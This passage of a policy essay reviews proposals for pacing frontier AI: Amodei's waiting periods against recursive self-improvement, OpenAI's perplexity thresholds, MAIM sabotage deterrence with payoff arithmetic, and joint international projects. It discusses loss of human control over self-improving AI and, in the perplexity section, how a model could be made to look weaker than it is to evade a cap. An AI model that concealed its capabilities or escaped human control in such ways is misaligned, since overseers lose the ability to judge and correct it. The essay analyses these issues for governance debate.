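The first principle covers internal use, which is important because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. A law that applied only to released models would not cover this.

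Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both points in his reply to the November essay.

The outline combines features of an if-then commitment with features of a ban:

| | If-then commitment | Amodei's outline | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
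| What happens by default | Development continues | Development continues, with waits | Development stops at fixed limits |
| What makes a company wait | A worrying test result | Every powerful new model, and any safety standard it has not met | Nothing further; the limits apply from the start |
| Who is bound | Companies that make the promise | Every frontier company in the country | Member states, with possible force against others |
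| Who decides whether work can go on | The company | A government agency, at least in part | The United States and China |

Amodei's safety thresholds are essentially if-then commitments that a company could not rewrite when they became inconvenient, which Anthropic did with its own in February. They still depend on tests that might miss a danger. The waiting period is more like a ban because it applies whatever the tests show. It also targets recursive self-improvement, which ControlAI's bill and Aguirre's four measures would restrict much more severely.

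### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He does not think today's AI can do this, but it may be able to soon. He compares a waiting period before each model helps build the next to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep self-improvement from running out of control and give people time to study the model. Safety research would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

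Nobody knows how soon such a loop could start. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. These results suggest that AI is getting good at research, but they don't show when it could do all of it.

Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait. Amodei said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the wait. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that once recursive self-improvement took off, six more generations of Anthropic's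 model, Claude, would bring AI to the level of capability that matters.

The table below uses his six generations and adds the assumptions that a company waits before starting each one, that all capabilities research stops during the wait, and that the rest of the work takes as long as it would have anyway. In the steady case, that work takes 180 days for every generation. In the accelerating case, it takes 180 days for the first and half as long for each one after that.

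| Wait before each generation | Six generations, steady | Six generations, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 days | 354 days |
| 14 days | 1,164 days (8% longer) | 438 days (24% longer) |
| 60 days | 1,440 days (33% longer) | 714 days (about twice as long) |
| 90 days | 1,620 days (50% longer) | 894 days (about 2.5 times as long) |

A wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would gain 360 to 540 days over the six generations, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A 14-day wait would gain 84 days.

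The wait matters most if progress accelerates. In the accelerating case with no wait, the sixth generation takes less than six days, and any number of further generations would fit into the next six days. A 90-day wait would limit them to four a year. The 14-day wait would limit them to 26 a year, which is still very high.

These figures probably overstate the delay, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. If the older model did the same research half as fast as the new one, a 60-day wait would delay the company by only 30 days. Safety research that also improved capabilities would reduce the delay further. A waiting period also limits how often models can improve their successors, but not how large each improvement is. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating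 from where it is today", as Common Dreams reports.

### What Anthropic has done without a law

Besides the 14-day wait, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if the work has not gone well enough by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and more than 100 others will follow, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. The company is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

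It is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves for the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a filing of 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. A false statement in that filing could bring legal trouble, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough, and what counts as safety research during the 14 days.

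Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem by checking such claims from inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators. But Anthropic's redactions make METR's October assessment hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz says AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

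### OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. They ask for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also ask that a company have to show its safeguards are sufficient before it goes beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

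The thresholds resemble Amodei's, but the limits do more than set the pace of development. Altman and Brockman think that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. MIRI's case rests mainly on the difficulty of alignment, whereas this reason for holding back would still apply if researchers solved alignment. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it, but they name no level at which development would have to stop. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

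To set the thresholds, they would use a measure called perplexity alongside other tests. A language model works by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives every token that actually comes next a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better predictions. For a test text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token:

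log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the latest ones, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If the company uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2.

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and he wants companies to agree on a limit they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. Perplexity has one clear advantage over the FLOP limits in MIRI's draft, since it would reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms.

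Pachocki admits four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out:

- Companies train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after pretraining. Reasoning step by step, for example, makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger leaps in intelligence.

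The third weakness is serious. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A cap just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index would rise if perplexity stayed the same, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. His estimate was 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best such models overall, or 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything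 the cap did not cover.

A company could also make a model look weaker than it is. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. Altman and Brockman's limit is also relative to people, and perplexity cannot show how far a model exceeds a person because it compares models with one another.

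Yudkowsky had a different complaint about OpenAI's graph, which marks the scores at which its models gained particular abilities. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If that remains true, regulators could enforce a perplexity limit perfectly without knowing whether the limit was safe.

### Whether to slow down or stop

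Amodei calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

The argument about authoritarian states is strongest against stopping alone. MIRI's agreement would also bind China, so Amodei would have to show that China would refuse to sign or would cheat. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Anthropic was more open to the idea in June 2026, when it suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, loosely modeled on nuclear missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

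The same argument also creates a problem for pacing. Freedom Bunker reports that, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the example above, a 60-day wait before each of six generations would delay American companies by 360 days, which could be their entire lead. Chinese companies that learn from American models might slow down too, and Amodei supports export controls to hold them back. But if he is right that losing the lead would be dangerous, an American law alone could not safely provide the two years he hopes for.

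Advocates of a ban think that people who propose slowing down misunderstand the danger. Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Amodei's first essay seemed to him like slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but after the second essay he revised the lower speed to 85. Sanders similarly says that a driver near a cliff should hit the brakes rather than ease off the gas. Casar and Miotti also want a ban rather than a slowdown.

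These comparisons assume that nobody can tell where the danger begins and that reaching that point would be fatal. Amodei doubts the first assumption because he expects researchers to learn this from models whose failures are still survivable. If they can, an extra year or two might be very valuable, but MIRI's researchers expect the hardest problems to appear only later. Amodei says he believes AI can be made safe, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why, or of how Amodei would notice if he were wrong.

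Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, object specifically to the safety thresholds. Neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, so Westover and Sheffield think approving models one at a time is bound to fail. Common Dreams quotes them as warning that companies might then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which does not require anyone to judge a model.

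### Whether to trust the companies' proposals

Other critics distrust the companies proposing the rules. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them if they get in its way. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators, which Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He thinks the result would look more like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud.

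Anthropic's October rules partly address this problem by barring evaluators from holding shares in the company they examine. Amodei's November outline goes further, because the law would require evaluators and let the government block a model. Under either, an evaluator could still hope for a job at the company later.

Some people in the industry worry about the government instead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complains that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the officials in charge honest. According to Freedom Bunker, he also expects that rules only large companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. A ban would give officials even more power, though it would leave large companies with much less to protect from competitors.

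Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of Amodei's proposals but does not expect Anthropic to fight for them. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. But Bullock says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says that passing as much of his outline as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock wants someone to write the strong bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

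## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to restrain both the United States and China without a law or a treaty. An American law on pacing would not bind China, and a treaty would bind it only if it signed. Under MAIM, if a state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and a government that expects this has little reason to try. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) modeled the idea on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each superpower can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he took charge of AI at Meta in 2025.

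### Why a rival's project is a threat either way

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the United States would have good reason to stop a Chinese project close to superintelligence, because American survival would be at risk whether or not China kept control of the system. The system might kill Americans along with everyone else if China lost control of it, and otherwise it might give China weapons that could defeat the American nuclear arsenal. China would have the same reason to stop an American project.

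MAIM's great advantage is that this argument can persuade people who reject the book's argument. A leader who doubts that superintelligence would kill everyone has little reason to sign MIRI's treaty, but has even more reason to fear a rival's superintelligence, because a rival that can control the system can use it.

Six months later, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja expanded on the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They point out that no government could rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", their name for AI research that runs without people. It could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

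Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could pull so far ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that the country behind might steal the leader's model or still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states cannot stake their security on the hope that automated research will achieve little. That is a fair point about how governments plan for the worst, but it doesn't show that a lead in intelligence would produce working weapons before the other side could react. If it would not, the case for early sabotage is much weaker.

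### From spying to strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses, each more serious than the one before:

1. *Espionage*, to learn what the rival is building.
2. *Covert sabotage*, which slows or spoils the project without an open confrontation.
3. *Overt cyberattacks* on the project.
4. *Physical strikes* on data centers.
5. *Wider hostilities*, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

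The rival can back down at any step. Hendrycks and Khoja think the early steps would be effective because frontier AI depends on enormous data centers that are hard to hide or protect, on companies with poor security, and on a fragile supply of chips. A state could strengthen its defenses, but doing so would take time and money away from its AI development.

The threats are meant for projects that could upset the balance of power, and ordinary commercial AI could continue. Hendrycks's example of a red line, a point at which sabotage would follow, is "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research".

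Deterrence between major powers is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, companies would guard their models' weights against theft, and safeguards would stop users from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The third, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. It includes making more AI chips in the United States in case China attacks Taiwan, where most of them are made.

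The first and third parts are in tension. A government that builds chip factories and ever larger data centers to stay competitive also acquires most of what it needs to seek dominance, so its rivals have to guess which it intends.

### Description or recommendation

Much of *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as an existing situation. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the default regime, arguing that states already have both the motive and the means for sabotage, and they deny advocating attacks. To maintain the regime, they recommend that governments make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build large data centers far from cities, and use inspections to tell threatening projects from harmless ones. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the aim as turning "unstructured preemption" into a more stable kind of deterrence.

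The factual part is better read as a forecast, as Delaney reads it in his review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. In his version, great powers *will* come to fear for their survival and *will* use force. In April 2025 a MIRI researcher asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few governments yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as officials learn more, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also observe that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. This is good evidence that states could sabotage AI projects, but weaker evidence that they would choose to.

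If the forecast is right and governments are going to attack one another's AI projects anyway, clearer warnings and inspections can only help. But if it is wrong, encouraging governments to prepare such attacks might create the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage.

### What it would take to deter

Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, would lose 20 if a rival sabotaged its project, and gets 0 if it holds back. The numbers are only illustrative. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, racing is worth on average

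100 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q* = 100 − 120*q*

Racing is therefore the better choice unless *q* is above 100 ÷ 120, or about 0.83. More generally, if the prize is worth *G*, sabotage causes a loss of *C*, and holding back causes a loss of *D*, racing is the better choice unless *q* is above (*G* + *D*) ÷ (*G* + *C*).

| Change to the example | Racing pays unless sabotage succeeds with a probability above |
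|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| Winning is worth 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Winning is worth 30 | 0.60 |
| Being sabotaged costs 100 | 0.50 |
| Holding back costs 10 | 0.92 |
| Holding back costs 20, as much as being sabotaged | 1.00, so no threat is enough |

The second row is a problem for MAIM because deterrence is hardest to achieve between the governments that would most want it. The more decisive a government expects superintelligence to be, the more reason it has both to sabotage a rival's project and to race to build its own.

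Deterrence depends on what the government that might race believes *q* to be. If the United States is 90% sure that it could stop a Chinese project, it will think China is deterred, since racing would be worth −8. But if Chinese leaders put the figure at 70%, they will value racing at +16 and race. Such disagreements are likely because states hide their ability to sabotage. Demonstrating a method of attack would help a rival block it.

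Deterrence also has to work on everyone. Suppose two governments estimate *q* independently, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.75 to 1. The average, 0.875, is high enough to deter. But each government has a one-in-three chance of estimating *q* below 0.83 and racing, so the chance that at least one races is 1 − (2/3)², or 56%.

Doubt about the red line has a similar effect. Before a rival can act, it has to notice the project and decide that the project has crossed the line. If the probability that it does both in time is *r*, the chance of stopping the project is *r* × *q*. Even if *q* is 0.95, *r* has to be above 0.88 to deter racing. If *r* is 0.8, the project is stopped only 76% of the time and racing is worth about +9.

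A vague line can also lead a rival to attack a state that was holding back. If that happened 30% of the time, a state that held back would lose 6 on average, and *q* would need to be above 0.88 to deter it. Deterrence therefore requires a believable promise to leave a state that holds back alone, as well as a believable threat.

### MIRI's conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, who later helped write the MIRI agreement, analyzed these problems in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which MIRI published as his own view. He lists seven conditions that deterrence has to meet and finds problems with how MAIM would meet almost all of them.

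| Condition | Abecassis's view of MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line | Automated research comes so late that crossing the line may leave no time to respond |
| Rivals can monitor the line | Foreign spies would have to judge abilities that even a model's developers predict badly |
| States can communicate the line clearly | *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define it precisely |
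| The threatening state is able to act | Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it |
| The threatening state is willing to act | Open attacks risk escalation, though a ladder would help a state show resolve |
| The threat outweighs the gain | A delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
| The other government responds to costs and benefits | Leaders often avoid risks, but fear or ambition could make them gamble |

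One problem is that a company can hand its research over to AI gradually, so there may never be a day when it clearly crosses the line. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes so little at each step that no single step seems worth a war.

Later evidence supports him. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not determine how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably know less.

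Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would make the line easier to monitor. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to monitor the line before it can make a believable threat against a rival that crosses it. The state could threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI instead, but that would be closer to blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

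He is also skeptical about what sabotage can achieve. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress, though more slowly.

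In the example above, a delay is a weak deterrent. If more than one in five sabotaged projects recovered and won anyway, a state would do better by racing even if sabotage were certain. A rival could make up for this by threatening wider attacks, which would leave the racing state worse off, as in the fourth row of the numerical table. Deterrence theorists call this *punishment*, as opposed to *denial*, which makes the project itself likely to fail. Abecassis warns that punishment is much more likely to escalate.

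Hendrycks and Khoja answer several of these points:

- *Speed.* Most projections say that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. If it turned out to be faster, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line.
- *Vagueness.* Deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.
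- *Delay.* MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. The racing state has to spend resources on protecting itself, its rivals learn what it intends, and it may choose less dangerous methods of development.

The point about delay is a good one. MIRI's ban would also buy time, and several years of slower progress would be valuable if governments used them well. The example about infrastructure is much less convincing, because a country gains little by shutting down America's power grid and could lose everything. If the punishment is 100 times as large as the gain, a 1% chance of it is enough to deter, so nobody needs to know exactly where the line is. With superintelligence the gain could be enormous, and the same vagueness could make racing worthwhile.

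Neither reply removes the circularity. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept mutual inspection because the alternative is an all-out race that could end in war. This is possible, but it depends on the hope that both governments will see the danger the same way, and MIRI's case for a treaty depends on a similar hope.

### The objections from RAND

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, responded to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). According to Hendrycks and Khoja, three of their objections are about cost, legitimacy and mistakes.

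One objection is that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well race. This is the case in the last row of the table, where holding back is as bad for the state as being sabotaged and no threat is enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all automated research. A government that complied could then keep the rest of its AI industry, so it would lose less by holding back than by being attacked. This works if the forbidden part is small and easy to separate from the rest. Abecassis doubts that it is, since a model that programs better will usually also be better at AI research. The government also has to trust that its rival is holding back, or it might lose the race by complying.

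Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one acting coercively. But a government can also describe its own project as self-defense, by arguing that a rival would otherwise achieve dominance first. Each side could then believe that the other had started the conflict.

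The third objection is that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is dangerous but blame the race, which would give states reasons to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Their reply depends on their forecast that states would resort to sabotage anyway.

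Michael Mazarr, one of the three researchers, has since restated the case against MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. This contradicts Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that frontier AI is easy to disrupt, though both could be partly right. Stopping one giant project for a few months is much easier than crippling a whole country's AI industry, but MAIM might require crippling the industry if a state were determined enough to rebuild.

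Mazarr would rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller make a related proposal to deter conflict by making the United States more resilient, partly because countries are racing in the belief that the first to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage. In the example, resilience reduces the value of winning. If that value is 30, sabotage has to succeed only 60% of the time to deter. However, resilience is little help against a system that nobody controls.

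### Whether the standoff would be stable

*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection, that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Without one, its author expects miscalculation and conflict.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium if players can choose at random among their options. It is more useful to ask whether there is an equilibrium where both states hold back and neither attacks.

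Whether the standoff is stable depends on what the states can see. This example uses the earlier payoffs and assumes for simplicity that sabotage always works. If a rival can see what a state is doing, and attacks if and only if the state races, then racing brings the state −20 and holding back brings it 0. The state therefore holds back, the rival has no reason to attack, and the standoff is stable.

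Now suppose the rival has to decide whether to attack without knowing whether the state is racing. The state loses 20 if it is attacked, whether it was racing or not. If it isn't attacked, it gains 100 by racing and 0 by holding back. Holding back is never better than racing, so the state races, and the rival expects this and attacks.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a similar outcome in a different model. He treats the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. If they played repeatedly, each might cooperate for fear of retaliation, as happens in many such games. Superintelligence could remove that fear, because a state that won outright would not have to worry about later rounds.

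Deterrence therefore depends on how well states can see each other's AI progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may misjudge a rival's progress or miss a sudden advance. Hendrycks and Khoja do not mention the LessWrong post, but they answer Arnold much as they answer RAND. They say that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would improve visibility through inspections and regular talks about what each side considers unacceptable.

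They also think critics compare MAIM too closely with MAD. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, so it needs weapons that would survive the attack and has to know who launched it. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival finishes, and the fear of sabotage can deter the rival even if nobody could trace the sabotage. This difference answers some objections but makes visibility a bigger problem, because judging how close a secret project is to success is harder than noticing a missile strike.

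### What Wang says now

On 22 November 2026 Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang was reacting to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang considers AI research "much less intellectually demanding".

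The inference is weaker than it sounds, because mathematicians had not yet checked the proof and because Wang himself lists experimentation and specialized know-how among the things that models still lack. Both matter much more in AI research than in pure mathematics.

Still, if he is right, states are close to the red line Hendrycks named. Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a system a thousand times smarter than humans. He criticizes colleagues in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and think the only problem is building it safely. In TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he says a good future probably requires the whole industry to depart from its "default path".

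In a follow-up the next day, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and signed the SI Accords, a voluntary agreement among leading AI companies. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also called on all labs to use the vast majority of their computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

Companies do these things by choice, whereas in 2025 Wang and his co-authors relied on the threats of rival states. Zuckerberg's proposal resembles the distinction that MAIM requires between ordinary AI services and a bid for dominance. But the same data center can do both kinds of work, so a foreign government would need some way to check which it was doing. According to Lichtenberg, Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI. If Meta used the resulting capacity to automate AI research, its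 data centers could become targets under the strategy that Wang helped to write.

### A rival to the ban or a route to it

Abecassis begins his essay with Yudkowsky's 2023 statement that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. Yudkowsky's proposal and MAIM both assume that outsiders can detect dangerous AI development in time and that they can stop it. If either assumption is false, force will fail both under MAIM and under a treaty.

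Under the MIRI agreement, states would first agree on rules and inspections, and could attack only as a last resort, with limits on the attack and a review afterward. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. Attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous in either case, but a country that had already accepted the rules would be somewhat less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a general war. MIRI's red line is also a number, 10²⁴ FLOP, which states could debate in advance more easily than whether research has become "fully automated", and would find harder to dispute after an attack.

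In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, that a treaty would be worthless without verification, and that states would break a treaty unless they feared force. The last two points are good objections to the 2023 pause letter, but they hardly apply to MIRI's draft agreement, which was written later and provides for both inspections and the use of force. The first point does apply to MIRI's draft, because a government that wants AI for its military may refuse to sign.

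Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as "an organic pathway toward cooperation". On this view, states first threaten one another with the means they already have, which gives them a reason to accept inspections. Methods such as checking the location of chips gradually replace spying and sabotage, and this could lead to an agreement that states can enforce. MIRI's plan also starts with small steps, which a government could take under either strategy.

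The outcome of deterrence depends on where states draw the red line. If they forbid only fully automated research, companies can keep training more capable models almost until the point of danger, and MIRI's limits would get harder to enforce every year. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to last only "some years", until states can move to something more stable, whereas MIRI is prepared to wait decades.

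Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, which are both easier to observe than a model's abilities. States would then be deterring advanced AI development altogether, which is most of what the MIRI agreement would do, but without a treaty. He would also offer rewards for compliance, such as a share of AI's benefits. China would probably find such a line easier to accept if it applied equally to the United States, and the two governments would then have most of the terms of a treaty.

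The greatest risk on this path is that states start sabotaging each other's projects before they agree on anything. A government that had suffered an attack would want to hide its next project and protect it better. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as an escalation, but a government under attack is unlikely to follow this advice. It would also be reluctant to tell foreign inspectors where its chips are, since that information would help rivals plan the next attack.

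## Joint international projects

States sabotage a rival's AI project because they expect to lose if it succeeds. They would have less reason to do so if they owned part of it, and several researchers have proposed that states build advanced AI together. Many people call any such plan a "CERN for AI", though the plans range from buying Europe more computing power to outlawing every other developer in the world. Most fit one of three designs:

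- *A single permitted builder.* Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one institution that alone may develop advanced AI. A worldwide moratorium would stop everyone else.
- *A shared research center.* European states founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to pool expertise and money for research that no single country could afford, as Chatham House describes it. CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes a European version for AI, which would bar nobody from building elsewhere.
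- *A consortium led by one state.* Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an American-led group of democracies, modeled on Intelsat, the organization that states created to own the first global satellite communications system.

| | MAGIC | Center like CERN | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs it | The states that sign its treaty | Its member states | A board of member countries, with 52% of the equity in American hands |
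| Who may build outside it | Nobody, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Anyone | Members need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP; other countries lose AI-related trade if they go above it without permission |
| How states share the benefits | Equitably among all signatories | Members use the computing power and the results | Profits follow investment, with 10% of the equity reserved for all countries that comply |
| If nobody solves safety | It stops building and waits | Companies carry on regardless | It follows a scaling policy that members have yet to write, and founding members hold kill switches |

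### How the three designs would work

MAGIC would be one of the most secure facilities on Earth, cut off from the internet and in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its staff would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for provably safe designs with the same capabilities. They would move on to more capable models slowly, and only if they succeeded. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. Outside MAGIC, cloud companies would have to refuse large training runs, and members would control exports of AI chips. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether this is politically feasible. They also leave open how members would vote, which matters because someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to build on.

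A center like CERN is easier to set up because nobody would have to stop developing AI. CFG, a European think tank, wants it to give Europe the computing power to train its own frontier models. CFG argues that making frontier AI safe is still an unsolved scientific problem, and that the EU "cannot gamble on foreign, profit-driven companies" to solve it. The center might well produce useful safety research, but it would also add a competitor to the AI race.

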